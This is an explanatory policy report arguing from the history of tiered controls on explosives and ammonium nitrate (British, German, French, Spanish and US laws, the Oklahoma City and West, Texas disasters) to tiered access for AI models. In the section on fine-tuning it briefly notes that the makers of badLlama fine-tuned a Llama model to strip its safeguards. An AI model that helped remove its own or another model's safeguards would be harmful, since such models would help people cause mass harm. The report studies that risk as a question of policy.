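# Tiered public access to hazardous materials and tools as a model for AI

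## What is tiered access, and what is being argued from it to AI?

Tiered access means that the more harm an item could do, the stricter the conditions for getting it. Governments apply such rules to chemicals, radioactive sources, firearms, pesticides and disease-causing microbes. For example, anyone can buy a smoke detector, a hospital needs a licence for its strongest radiation sources, and nobody can buy a nerve agent. Some AI companies and researchers now propose treating AI the same way, with broad access for everyone and restrictions only on the capabilities that could cause mass harm.

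### The ladder of controls

The details vary by country and by item, but most of these rules fall on one of five rungs.

The lowest tier is free sale. Pharmacies sell instant cold packs, which may contain ammonium nitrate, without asking buyers any questions. According to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertilizer, mining and construction firms use it in explosives, and it was the main explosive in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing.

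At the next tier up, anyone may still buy, but the seller must report suspicious purchases. Ordinary customers never notice this duty. A shop in the European Union, for example, can sell acetone, a common solvent, to any member of the public, but must file a suspicious-transaction report with the authorities if a purchase gives reasonable grounds for suspicion.

Registration adds a record of who the buyer is. The Oklahoma Administrative Code's *Ammonium Nitrate Security* rule, for example, requires fertilizer retailers to record the date of each sale, the quantity, and the number on the buyer's driving licence or other photo identification. No one assesses whether the buyer should have the fertilizer. The record mainly helps investigators later, though it may also deter buyers who don't want to be traced.

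With a licence, an official judges the buyer before the sale. A farmer in Britain who wants a shotgun, for example, applies to the police for a certificate, which they can refuse. The step from registration to licensing is the largest between tiers. Up to registration, a customer who gives a true name can normally buy the goods, but from licensing upward the customer needs an official's approval first.

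Prohibition is the strictest tier, and the usual example is the nuclear bomb, which no private citizen may own. The economics writer Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, puts a tank with a working main gun in the same class. US federal law lets a private owner register such a gun as a "destructive device" after a background check and a tax payment, so it is not strictly banned, but a sufficiently demanding licence looks like a ban to almost everyone.

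### What a tier can turn on

Ammonium nitrate appears in more than one of these tiers because a rule can depend on the item, its amount or concentration, the person, and the purpose or place.

A rule about the item alone is the easiest to apply, since the seller only has to read a label. A rule based on concentration can make finer distinctions. The US export control list, in a copy published as *Classification Details*, covers dry fertilizer blends with more than 15 percent ammonium nitrate by weight. The threshold can matter more than which chemical is listed. In 2007 the House of Representatives passed a bill to control sales of ammonium nitrate fertilizer with 33 percent nitrogen or more, as the Los Angeles Times' *Fertilizer law seen as weak on security* reported. Pure ammonium nitrate is only 35 percent nitrogen, so that threshold would have covered little except the nearly undiluted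 product. Legislators removed the figure in last-minute revisions and left the Department of Homeland Security to decide what to regulate.

Rules about the person can be based on age, criminal record, training or simply identity. Banks have the most developed version, known as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which they identify a client and verify that the client is who they claim to be. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes applying the same standard to companies that rent out the computing power AI developers use to train their models. Something similar is under way with access to the models themselves. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as focusing less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities,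 which in this report's terms is a move from rules about the item to rules about the person.

Legislators usually care most about purpose and place, which are also the hardest to check. The US statute on ammonium nitrate, in LegalFix's *Regulation of the sale and transfer of ammonium nitrate*, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to ensure that farmers' access is not "unduly burdened". Sellers cannot see a buyer's purpose, so the rules rely on proxies such as occupation or delivery address. EU law has a formal category, the professional user, for buyers who need a restricted explosives precursor (a chemical with ordinary uses that can also be used to make an explosive) for a trade, business or profession.

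### How people get hold of an AI model

Applying tiered access to AI requires knowing what the "item" is. A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of model weights, a very large set of numbers that a developer produces by training the model on data. These numbers determine how the model turns a user's prompt into a response (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, *Open-Access AI*, 2024). Anyone who has the files containing the weights can copy them.

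Most people have only hosted access to a model: they type a request into a web page or app, the operator runs the model on its own servers, and they receive the answer but never the weights. Software developers get the same kind of access through an API, which lets one program call another. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that because every request goes through the operator, it can monitor requests, limit their number, and identify and block a user at any time. The operator can also change the model without notice, and users may have to send it material they would prefer to keep private.

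An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, lists Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the developers that have released such models, though not always their most advanced ones. Users still need hardware to run them. Solaiman and colleagues say Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight specialized processors costing about $25,000 each, or roughly $200,000 before servers and electricity. Renting machines by the hour avoids that upfront cost. They also note that a small model derived from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's work runs on a personal computer.

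Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Nobel and colleagues give the example of an engineer retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes like him. Operators of hosted models often allow fine-tuning too, but on their own terms. OpenAI, for example, bars some kinds of training material and requires customers to put their data on its servers. People who have a model's weights can fine-tune it as they like, and some have done so to remove its safeguards, as the makers of the Llama variant badLlama did. But weights are normally released without the training data, so outsiders can adjust a model but cannot easily rebuild it on a new design.

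### Two meanings of democratization

Companies on both sides of the open-weight question call what they do "democratizing" AI, but they often mean different things. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of the word: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider sharing of the profits, and public say over how it is governed. Research papers also vary in how they use the word. Some of those reviewed in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) treat democratization as affordable, fair access, while others treat it as public control over AI.

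Two meanings of "democratization" matter most for tiered access. One is wide use of a service. OpenAI lists "democratized access" among its principles, which it explains as making tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse, using identity checks to decide who gets the more advanced ones. In this sense, everyone can be a customer while the company keeps the model. The other meaning is the freedom to own and alter the model. This falls under Seger and colleagues' heading of development, which also covers education, computing grants and much else. In July 2026 a large group of companies made the case for this freedom in a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), arguing that organizations that hold the weights can keep control of their data, adapt the model to their own work, and avoid dependence on a single provider. OpenAI also signed the letter,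 so the same company can support both ideas.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be the user's property, rather than something a company lets people use under its own guidelines. He also acknowledges that open weights make gatekeeping impossible. A tiered system built entirely on hosted access could give every adult an excellent assistant without letting any of them own one.

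A tool can benefit many people even if few people use it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery, which mainly helps pharmaceutical researchers but which someone could repurpose to find new toxins. A small group could use the tool under controls, and the resulting medicines could still reach anyone who needs them.

### The argument in premises

In the argument below from hazardous goods to AI, a "mass-harm capability" is an ability of a material or an AI system that could help someone kill many people or do comparable damage.

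1. Most people may use most hazardous goods.
2. Governments restrict only a small top tier of those goods.
3. This arrangement keeps harm tolerable at an acceptable cost.
4. AI capabilities can be sorted in the same way, with the mass-harm capabilities in a small top tier.
5. So broad access to AI and restriction of mass-harm capabilities can coexist.

OpenAI states almost exactly this conclusion in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), writing that broad access to general models "can coexist" with tighter controls on higher-risk capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) applies the idea to model weights, recommending tiers of open-weight release that depend on demonstrated safety. Even strong advocates of openness tend to allow for a top tier. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that broad access to powerful systems is itself the answer to many cyber risks, but for biological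 risks he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate on responsible deployment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

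Anyone can check the premises about what the public may buy and what governments restrict by reading the rules. The third premise, that harm stays tolerable, is much harder to establish because it requires showing that the restrictions caused the low level of harm, and then weighing the remaining harm against the benefits of access. Smith gives the example of cars, which the public may own even though a driver can commit mass murder with one, because controlling them like guns would wreck the economy.

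When applied to AI, the same analogies support opposite conclusions. Smith expects AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) to become more dangerous than any gun, and he asks why they are in the free-sale tier, with no licensing. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, likens unrestricted access to handing very big guns to all 8.3 billion people and hoping that the good ones outshoot the bad. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), uses the comparison to argue against restriction. It counts fertilizer vendors among the people who already stand between a would-be attacker and a weapon, and concludes that prevention need not depend entirely on the model. It argues that powerful open models should be legal by default, and that governments should restrict them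 only on confident evidence of a risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. The commentary also held that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That was defensible in August 2025 but is a poor reading now. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, a 2026 editorial that opposes restricting access to models, calls the leading systems extraordinarily good hackers.

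The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "broad access" could mean wide use of a hosted service or the freedom to own and alter a model. The hazardous goods in the first premise are mostly things people own. A gardener can take fertilizer home and mix it with other things without the shop's supervision. Tiered access to a hosted AI model is closer to letting people use fertilizer on the seller's premises. That may be a good arrangement, but the history of fertilizer sales supports it less directly than the analogy suggests. The claim that people should be free to own and alter models needs a separate argument.

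### Three tests

Three questions help to show how far any particular regime, whether for fertilizer or for AI, supports the argument.

A concentration limit works if the diluted product still does its ordinary job, but it may not be possible to separate the dangerous part of an AI model from the useful part in this way. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device won't be used for harm, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model. It concluded that the only sure way to prevent misuse is to keep people away from the model itself and give them a narrow service. The Mint editorial similarly argues that the intelligence that makes new models dangerous also makes them useful. However, developers already train models to refuse some requests and answer others, which assumes that a usable line exists between the dangerous and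 the useful.

A supplier can refuse a particular person only if it knows who is asking, has grounds to say no, and still controls the item when the person asks. A shopkeeper loses control of an item once it leaves the shop, although a buyer who wants more must come back. The operator of a hosted model keeps control over every request, while the publisher of model weights gives it up on release. Refusing someone also achieves little if they can get the item through a friend, resale, theft or a borrowed identity.

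The number of rejected applications doesn't show whether refusal reduces harm, because the people turned away may have been harmless or may have switched to another method or supplier (substitution). Measuring the effect requires comparing the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without the rule, which is difficult for rare events such as mass attacks. Refusal can also cause harm if it keeps a tool from people who would have used it for protection. The open-weights letter makes this argument about cybersecurity, where its signatories think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Amodei doubts that this argument holds in every field. He worries that in biology a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to put in place.

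## How did dynamite come to need a licence?

Nitroglycerine, a liquid explosive much stronger than gunpowder, came into commercial use in the 1860s and soon began killing the people who made and carried it. An explosion at the Nobel family's works in Stockholm in 1864 killed Alfred Nobel's younger brother Emil and several others. In April 1866 a cargo of nitroglycerine blew up a steamship at a dock in Panama, and later that month a leaking crate destroyed the Wells Fargo office in San Francisco. Britain's Nitro-glycerine Act of 1869 required a licence to import or store it.

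Nobel's own remedy was dynamite, which he patented in 1867. It was nitroglycerine soaked into a porous earth, and workers could pack it in sticks and carry it with far less risk of an accidental explosion. It was cheap, and mines, quarries and railway builders bought it in large quantities. One person could also carry enough of it in a bag to wreck a building.

### The Act of 1875

Britain's *Explosives Act 1875* is an early tiered law. It set out five kinds of place where people could keep gunpowder, with stricter conditions for larger amounts.

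| Place | Who had to approve | Gunpowder allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Home Secretary, usually with the local authority's assent | Whatever the licence fixed for each building |
| Magazine (a large depot) | Same as a factory | Same as a factory |
| Store (typically for a mine or quarry) | Local authority | Up to 2 tons, depending on construction and distance from other buildings |
| Registered premises (mostly shops) | Nobody, but the occupier registered each year for a fee of up to one shilling | 200 lb in a separate building or outdoor safe, 100 lb in an indoor safe, 50 lb elsewhere indoors |
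| Private premises, for the owner's use | Nobody | 30 lb (about 14 kg) |

The Act applied the same structure to dynamite and other explosives but left the government to set the amounts by order. Importing dynamite required a licence from the Home Secretary, and the government could ban any explosive it judged too dangerous.

Almost all of these conditions concerned buildings. An applicant for a store licence gave a name and occupation, but the local authority had to grant the licence if the site, construction and quantity met the rules. Factory rules covered lightning conductors, exposed iron and smoking, and suggested working clothes without pockets so that nobody carried in a match. Keeping gunpowder in the wrong place carried a fine of up to two shillings for each pound of powder.

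This was a sensible way to prevent accidents. Lightning can set off a careful shopkeeper's gunpowder as easily as a careless one's, and a thick wall protects the neighbours in either case. In 1883 an MP told the Commons that the Act had saved many lives in gunpowder factories and elsewhere. But the Act gave officials no way to turn away a person who wanted to cause an explosion.

### Five days in April 1883

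In January 1881 Fenians, Irish republicans fighting to end British rule, bombed an army barracks in Salford and killed a young boy. Over the next four years, groups funded by Irish Americans attacked government offices in Whitehall, the London Underground and Scotland Yard. In January 1885 they attacked the Tower of London and the House of Commons.

On 5 April 1883 police in Birmingham raided the shop of a man who had been making nitroglycerine. He called himself A. G. Whitehead and had set up two months earlier as a paperhanger and oil seller. His landlady said he behaved "in a quiet and gentlemanly manner", according to the Liverpool Mercury's *The Dynamite Plot*. Accounts of the case say that an employee of a chemical supplier had told the police about his unusually large orders. No law required that report, though EU law now requires sellers to make similar ones.

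Sir William Harcourt, the Home Secretary, gave notice of a bill the next day, a Friday. On Monday 9 April the Commons passed it through every stage, and the Lords passed it by half past eleven that night, only a few hours after receiving it. It became law on 10 April as the *Explosive Substances Act 1883*. The Spectator's *The Dynamite Bill* approved, comparing Parliament to people on a burning ship who must obey the officers instead of debating.

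Harcourt criticised the 1875 system in a speech recorded in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, the official record of debates. Any private person could keep 15 lb of dynamite, so he calculated that a lodging-house with ten residents could hold 150 lb. His sum is open to question, because the 1875 Act capped what a person kept "on the same premises". A registered shopkeeper could hold 60 lb, and local authorities could not refuse to register anyone. Harcourt said the man in custody in Birmingham could demand registration as soon as he was released.

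The new Act dealt mainly with crimes, however, and left most of those gaps open. Under the old law, making or possessing explosives with intent to commit a felony carried at most two years in prison. The 1883 Act raised the maximum to 20 years for possession with intent to endanger life or seriously damage property, and to life imprisonment for causing a dangerous explosion, even if nobody was hurt.

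The most contested part was section 4. The prosecution had to show only that someone knowingly had an explosive in circumstances that raised a reasonable suspicion of an unlawful purpose, and did not have to prove intent. The possessor then had to show a lawful purpose or face up to 14 years in prison. Harcourt compared this to an existing law under which a person caught at night with a picklock had to explain why they had it.

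Section 4 also covered the ingredients of explosives. Otherwise, Harcourt argued, a man like Whitehead could keep his materials in separate rooms and defy the law until he combined them. Lord Salisbury, the opposition leader in the Lords, objected that the definition covered sulphuric acid, sawdust and the silver nitrate that photographers used. In the Commons, members asked whether a poacher with a little gunpowder would be guilty. The government answered that innocent owners could explain themselves, and that any prosecution needed the Attorney General's consent.

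Salisbury accepted that there was an emergency, but he wanted a temporary law that Parliament could examine properly later. As Hansard records, the Lord Chancellor replied that the conspiracy might pass but that explosives would remain easy to make, move and use, so the danger was permanent. The law was still in force in 2020, when the UK Supreme Court decided *R v Copeland*. The defendant, a young man, had bought chemicals online and made a few grams of a sensitive explosive. He said he wanted to learn how explosives worked. The court ruled by three to two that experiment and self-education can be lawful purposes, and sent his case back for trial, where he would have to prove his purpose on the balance of probabilities. The majority noted that private experimentation with explosives had been legitimate under the 1875 Act, and that current British regulations still allow for some hobbyists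 keeping them.

### The certificate

Government orders dated 20 April, ten days after the 1883 Act, introduced a personal licence for dynamite. Anyone who wanted to keep it, privately or in a registered shop, now needed a certificate from the police or a court. The London Gazette printed the form, on which the official certified that the named applicant was "a fit person to keep" the explosives listed. The private certificate lasted a year at most, and the issuing authority could revoke it. Private owners of gunpowder did not need one, because Parliament had written the gunpowder allowance into the 1875 Act itself.

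To control dynamite, Britain had switched from vetting buildings to vetting people. Miners complained because they used it every day. According to Hansard, Harcourt told them in July 1883 that any man known to be respectable would have no difficulty getting a certificate. A miner who did not want one could draw a day's supply from the mine-owner's store.

The certificates had a weaker connection to the bombings. Hansard records that when Joseph Cowen, the member for Newcastle, asked whether people had been obtaining dynamite improperly under the old rules, Harcourt replied that nobody knew, and that this was the fault of those rules. The evidence the government did have suggested other sources. Whitehead had made his own explosive, and the Lord Chancellor had spoken of conspirators bringing material in from abroad. The unexploded bombs that police found at London railway stations in 1884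 contained American dynamite. A certificate for British buyers could not stop people from making or smuggling explosives, although the new possession offence let police arrest a bomber before he used them.

### Germany, France and Spain

Germany went further in a single law. In September 1883 anarchists tried to blow up the Kaiser at the unveiling of a monument on the Rhine, but their damp fuse failed. The following May the Reichstag took the bill from first to third reading in three days, according to its official record, the Reichstagsprotokolle. The Spectator described public feeling in Germany as "highly excited".

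Germany's law of 9 June 1884 required police permission to make, sell, import or possess explosives. Schlusser's *Bau- und Feuerpolizeiliche Vorschriften in Baden* (1924), a collection of building and fire regulations from one German state, reprints its main provisions. Makers and dealers had to keep a register of how much they handled, where it came from and where it went, and the police could inspect it at any time. Someone caught without a permit faced between three months and two years in prison, and the prosecution did not have to show suspicious circumstances. Like Britain, Germany made an exception for gunpowder. Schlusser notes that anyone in Baden could still occasionally make a small quantity without permission.

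Neither kind of law dealt well with theft. In March 1892, the anarchist known as Ravachol bombed the Paris apartment buildings of a judge and a prosecutor with dynamite that he and others had stolen the month before from a quarry that had a legitimate use for it. Vetting a quarry's owner does little good if its explosives store is easy to break into, so rules about who may have explosives still depend on the kind of physical precautions that the 1875 Act had emphasised.

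In December 1893 Auguste Vaillant threw a homemade bomb into the French Chamber of Deputies. Within days the deputies passed two laws that punished incitement in the press and membership of groups planning attacks, and tightened the penalties for holding explosives without authorisation or a legitimate reason. More bombings followed in Paris over the next few months, including Émile Henry's attack on customers at the Café Terminus in February 1894. In June an Italian anarchist stabbed President Sadi Carnot to death, and parliament responded with a third law, against anarchist propaganda. Opponents called the three laws the *lois scélérates*, or villainous laws.

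In November 1893 an anarchist threw two bombs into the audience at Barcelona's Liceu opera house, killing about 20 people. Spain's parliament passed a special law against explosives attacks in 1894 and a harsher one in 1896, after a bombing at a religious procession in Barcelona. The police rounded up hundreds of suspects and tortured some of them in Montjuïc castle. In 1897 another anarchist shot the prime minister, Antonio Cánovas, and said he was avenging the prisoners.

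A fall in bombings would not by itself prove that explosives laws had reduced violence, because a person who wants to kill one politician can use a knife or a pistol, as the killers of Carnot and Cánovas did. In the 1890s, knives and pistols were much poorer substitutes for dynamite in an attack on a theatre audience, so attacks of that kind gave a stronger case for controlling dynamite.

### The United States waits until 1970

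The United States also had bombings in these years, but it left the regulation of explosives mostly to states and cities. Congress first required licences nationally in October 1917, six months after the country entered the First World War. The federal Bureau of Mines ran the system, which covered making, selling, buying and possessing explosives. It was a wartime measure against sabotage and lapsed when the war ended.

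In 1927, therefore, no federal rule stopped Andrew Kehoe, a farmer and school board treasurer in Bath, Michigan, from buying dynamite and a war-surplus explosive that the government was supplying cheaply to farmers for clearing tree stumps. His neighbours were used to hearing blasts from his land. Over several months he hid hundreds of pounds of explosives under the village school, where he did maintenance work. On 18 May some of them exploded. Kehoe killed 38 children and several adults that day, including himself. The attack remains the deadliest on a school in American history.

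A licence might not have stopped Kehoe. He owned land, held local office and had an ordinary use for what he bought, so he would probably have passed Harcourt's test of respectable character. An enforced limit on quantity, like Britain's, would have been a bigger obstacle, because he needed far more than a farmer could use at one time. Vetting works best on people with warning signs in their past, and in 1927 Kehoe had little on record that an official would have checked.

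Congress revived the wartime system during the Second World War and again let it lapse. The Organized Crime Control Act of 1970 created permanent federal licensing after radical groups and others had carried out thousands of bombings in little more than a year. Manufacturers, importers and dealers needed a federal licence, and dealers could not sell to people under 21, convicted felons or several other groups. But customers buying from a dealer in their own state usually needed only to show identification and sign a form, a gap that Congress did not close until 2002.

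### Why the bombings declined

Historians mostly attribute the end of the Fenian campaign to police work, informers and Irish politics, and give the dynamite certificates little attention. A British spy, Thomas Beach, had spent years inside Clan na Gael, the Irish-American organisation behind much of the bombing. By 1885 many of the bombers were serving long sentences, and one of the most experienced, William Lomasney, had blown himself up under London Bridge. Peaceful nationalism also began to look more promising. Irish members held the balance of power in the Commons after the 1885 election, and Prime Minister William Gladstone introduced a bill for Irish home rule the following year.

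France and Spain both faced anarchist attacks, and both tightened their explosives laws in the 1890s. In France the bombings largely stopped after 1894, as many anarchists turned to trade unions and a Paris jury acquitted most of the defendants in a mass trial, which gave the movement fewer martyrs. In Barcelona they continued into the 1900s. Joan Rull, a paid police informer who was executed in 1908, planted some of the bombs himself. The two countries differed in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive, but the results differed so much after similar laws that explosives law seems unlikely to have been the deciding factor.

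Knowledge of how to make bombs was never under much control. Bomb manuals circulated throughout the period, and Johann Most, a German anarchist in New York, published a well-known one in 1885. Readers still had to obtain materials, handle them safely and avoid the police, and many failed. They could not ask a manual questions or find out from it what had gone wrong. People now worry that an AI model could give that kind of help.

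The licensing laws may still have done some good. Police could use them to arrest people who had not yet attacked anyone, and the laws probably deterred some would-be bombers who never appear in any record. Dynamite remained available to the miners and quarrymen who needed it, so the burden on ordinary users seems to have been modest.

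## What changed in the United States after the Oklahoma City bombing?

On 19 April 1995 Timothy McVeigh set off a truck bomb outside the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people. McVeigh's accomplice, Terry Nichols, had bought about 4,000 lb (1.8 tonnes) of ammonium nitrate fertilizer from a Kansas farm cooperative the previous autumn, in two purchases under a false name. Farmers in the area bought fertilizer in similar amounts, and no federal law required the cooperative to check who he was.

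The two men also broke into a quarry's explosives store, much as Ravachol had done in France a century earlier. Federal law restricted the sale of the quarry's explosives but not of fertilizer, so they stole the explosives and bought the fertilizer.

It is hard to say which check would have stopped McVeigh and Nichols. McVeigh had served with distinction in the Gulf War, and neither man had a criminal record that would have worried an official. A rule requiring photo identification would have made Nichols's false name harder to use, but McVeigh rented the truck with a forged driving licence.

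Over the next two decades Congress, the states and the fertilizer industry all responded, though some of the measures never took effect.

| Response | What it covers | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antiterrorism act, 1996 | Markers in plastic explosives | In force |
| Industry awareness scheme | Fertilizer dealers | Voluntary |
| State laws | Fertilizer sales, with rules that vary by state | In force |
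| Safe Explosives Act, 2002 | Buyers of finished explosives | In force |
| Ammonium nitrate act, 2007 | Buyers and sellers of fertilizer | Law passed, but no rule to enforce |
| Chemical-facility programme, 2007 | Security at sites holding dangerous chemicals | Enforced until July 2023, then lapsed |

### The 1996 act and the search for a safer fertilizer

The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act became law in April 1996. Its main explosives provision required manufacturers to mark plastic explosives with a chemical that dogs and screening machines can detect. The provision implemented a treaty that governments negotiated after the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing, and it did not cover fertilizer.

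Congress ordered the Treasury, which then ran the federal explosives office, to study whether manufacturers could tag explosives so that police could trace them, whether they could make common ingredients such as fertilizer inert, and whether controls on selling those ingredients were feasible. Congress left black powder and smokeless powder, which gun owners use in ammunition, out of the study.

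In its 1998 report *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings*, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended against requiring taggants at the level of threat the country then faced. Taggants are coded particles that survive an explosion and identify where the material came from. The council also found no practical additive that would reliably stop large amounts of concentrated ammonium nitrate from exploding. Such an additive would have made the product safer without anyone having to check the buyers.

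The committee therefore recommended that shops sell bagged ammonium nitrate only in mixtures that had not detonated in testing, unless the buyer showed identification and the seller kept a record. It said governments could add stricter controls if bombings became more common. It also wanted every buyer of finished explosives to have a permit, including people who bought from a dealer in their own state. Congress legislated on permits in 2002 but not on fertilizer sales until the end of 2007.

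### What dealers and states did

In the meantime, the fertilizer industry and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), the federal explosives regulator, set up an awareness scheme called "America's Security Begins With You". In its proposed ammonium nitrate rule, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS, 2011) described the scheme as a voluntary know-your-customer programme. It encouraged dealers to notice buyers who seemed out of place and to tell the authorities. Dealers had no legal duty to follow this advice, and it is difficult to know how many did.

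The market also moved away from ammonium nitrate to some extent. Many farmers switched to urea and liquid fertilizers, partly because of price. One manufacturer developed Sulf-N 26, a blend meant to be harder to detonate, and DHS officially designated it an anti-terrorism technology. When DHS asked in 2008 whether farmers could use substitutes, some respondents thought that farmers used ammonium nitrate mostly out of habit, while others said that it was the best source of nitrogen for certain crops.

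State governments went beyond asking for vigilance, and by 2011, DHS found, virtually every state regulated ammonium nitrate in some way, as a fertilizer, an explosive or both. These laws typically required buyers and sellers to register with a state body, and sellers to keep records for at least two years. Oklahoma, for example, required sellers to record a buyer's photo identification. Many states also let officials inspect premises and fine violators. But each state's law applied only within its borders, so a buyer could avoid one state's rules by buying in another.

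### Permits for finished explosives

Congress passed the Safe Explosives Act in November 2002 as part of the law that created DHS. It closed the gap that the 1970 act had left for in-state buyers. Since May 2003, almost anyone who receives explosives has needed a federal licence or permit. An occasional user can get a limited permit, which allows up to six purchases a year from dealers in the same state. Applicants send ATF their fingerprints and a photograph, and ATF also runs background checks on employees who will handle explosives. The act extended the ban on possessing explosives to most foreign nationals, people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces and people who have renounced US citizenship.

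This is close to the certificate Britain introduced for dynamite in 1883, and it has a similar exception for gunpowder. People can still buy up to 50 lb of black powder for use in antique guns without a permit.

The act did not cover the fertilizer that Nichols bought. ATF classes blasting mixtures made from ammonium nitrate as explosives, but not ammonium nitrate itself. A farmer can therefore buy the main ingredient without the permit that a mining company needs for the mixture.

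### The unfinished ammonium nitrate rule

In December 2007, Congress finally required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate fertilizer, through a section of a spending law often called the Secure Handling of Ammonium Nitrate Act. DHS proposed a rule in August 2011.

Under the proposal, buyers and sellers would apply to DHS for a registration number. DHS would check each applicant against the Terrorist Screening Database, the federal watchlist, and would normally approve or refuse the application within 72 hours. Rejected applicants could appeal. The proposal covered transactions of 25 lb or more, which exempted people buying cold packs.

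The buyer would give their registration number and show photo identification, and the seller would confirm that the registration was valid. A farmer could send someone else to collect the fertilizer, but the seller would have to check that the farmer had authorised it. Sellers would have to refuse anyone who did not meet these conditions, according to CISA, the DHS agency now responsible for the rule. They would also keep records of every transaction for two years, let inspectors see them, and report a theft or loss within a day of discovering it.

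This falls between registration and licensing on the ladder of controls. An official would check every buyer in advance, but only against a list of known or suspected terrorists, and nobody would ask whether the buyer needed the fertilizer. Nichols would have failed the watchlist check only if the authorities had already suspected him of terrorism. The identity check might have been the bigger obstacle, because he would have needed a convincing forged document.

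Thefts would have been hard to report because ammonium nitrate's weight and volume change in transit, as it spills from hoppers and railcars and absorbs water from the air. Companies told DHS that a 90-ton railcar commonly loses between 200 and 500 lb on the way. A thief could take several bags without causing a noticeable discrepancy.

DHS estimated that the rule would cost between $300 million and about $1 billion over ten years, with a central estimate of $671 million. About three-quarters of that was for checks at the point of sale, and most of the rest was for registration, record-keeping and the government's work. DHS did not quantify the benefits, but it calculated that the rule would pay for itself if it prevented one attack the size of the Oklahoma City bombing every 14 years.

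The United States had experienced one such attack in the previous 16 years, so at that rate the rule would not quite have paid for itself even if it had prevented every attack. But a single attack is a poor guide to how often they will happen. DHS also pointed to ammonium nitrate bombings abroad, including the 1998 attacks on the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and a series of truck bombings in Istanbul in 2003.

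The public comment period closed in December 2011, and DHS never issued a final rule. In June 2019 CISA released a redacted technical report by Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, and asked for comments on it. DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025) lists these steps and says CISA plans a supplementary proposal, but does not explain the delay.

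The record suggests some likely reasons. Scientists disagreed about which forms of ammonium nitrate would detonate, so it was hard to decide what the rule should cover. The costs to farmers and rural businesses were large and certain, while the benefits depended on attacks that might never happen. The law also protected farmers' access, which gave objectors a strong argument.

Nearly 19 years after Congress passed the law, no American farmer has a federal registration number for ammonium nitrate, and the rule has moved further from completion. In August 2024 DHS still listed it at the proposal stage, but by September 2025 DHS listed it as a "long-term action" with the date of the next step "To Be Determined". The only rule named for CISA in DHS's *2026 Statement of Regulatory Priorities* concerns the reporting of cyberattacks.

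The federal check on fertilizer buyers that Congress ordered does not exist, so American vendors screen buyers only because of state law or their own caution. This weakens the argument in the AI Frontiers commentary, which cites fertilizer vendors as a safeguard.

### Protecting the places that store chemicals

DHS made much more progress with a separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which it launched in 2007. CFATS required sites that held large amounts of a chemical to protect their stocks, but it did not limit who could buy the chemical.

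DHS listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest" and set a threshold quantity for each. A site that held more than the threshold had to report it through an online questionnaire. DHS then placed each site it judged high-risk in one of four tiers. These sites had to write a security plan that met 18 standards for areas such as fences, access control, cybersecurity and staff background checks. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities were classed as high-risk in 2023.

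Some chemicals were listed because an attack on the site could endanger people nearby, for example through an explosion that released toxic gas over a town. Others were listed because someone could steal them or obtain them by fraud and use them elsewhere. Ammonium nitrate was listed for both reasons. The theft thresholds were often low, because a thief needs far less of a chemical than it would take to endanger a neighbourhood in an attack on the site. The theft threshold for ammonium nitrate fertilizer was 2,000 lb, the size of each of Nichols's purchases. But DHS indefinitely postponed the reporting requirement for farmers, so it applied mainly to manufacturers, distributors and dealers.

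### West, Texas

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertilizer dealer's warehouse in the town of West, Texas. About 20 minutes later, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 15 people, most of them firefighters and other emergency responders, and damaged a school, a nursing home and many houses.

The company had told a Texas state agency that it held up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate, far above the CFATS threshold, but had never reported to DHS. The programme relied on companies to report themselves, so DHS did not know that the site was subject to regulation. Afterwards, DHS began comparing its records with other agencies' records to find more sites that had failed to report.

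Safety oversight had also been weak. The main federal programmes for preventing chemical accidents, run by the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), left ammonium nitrate off their lists of hazardous substances. OSHA had an older rule on storing it, but had last inspected the site in 1985. The company kept the fertilizer in wooden bins inside a wooden building.

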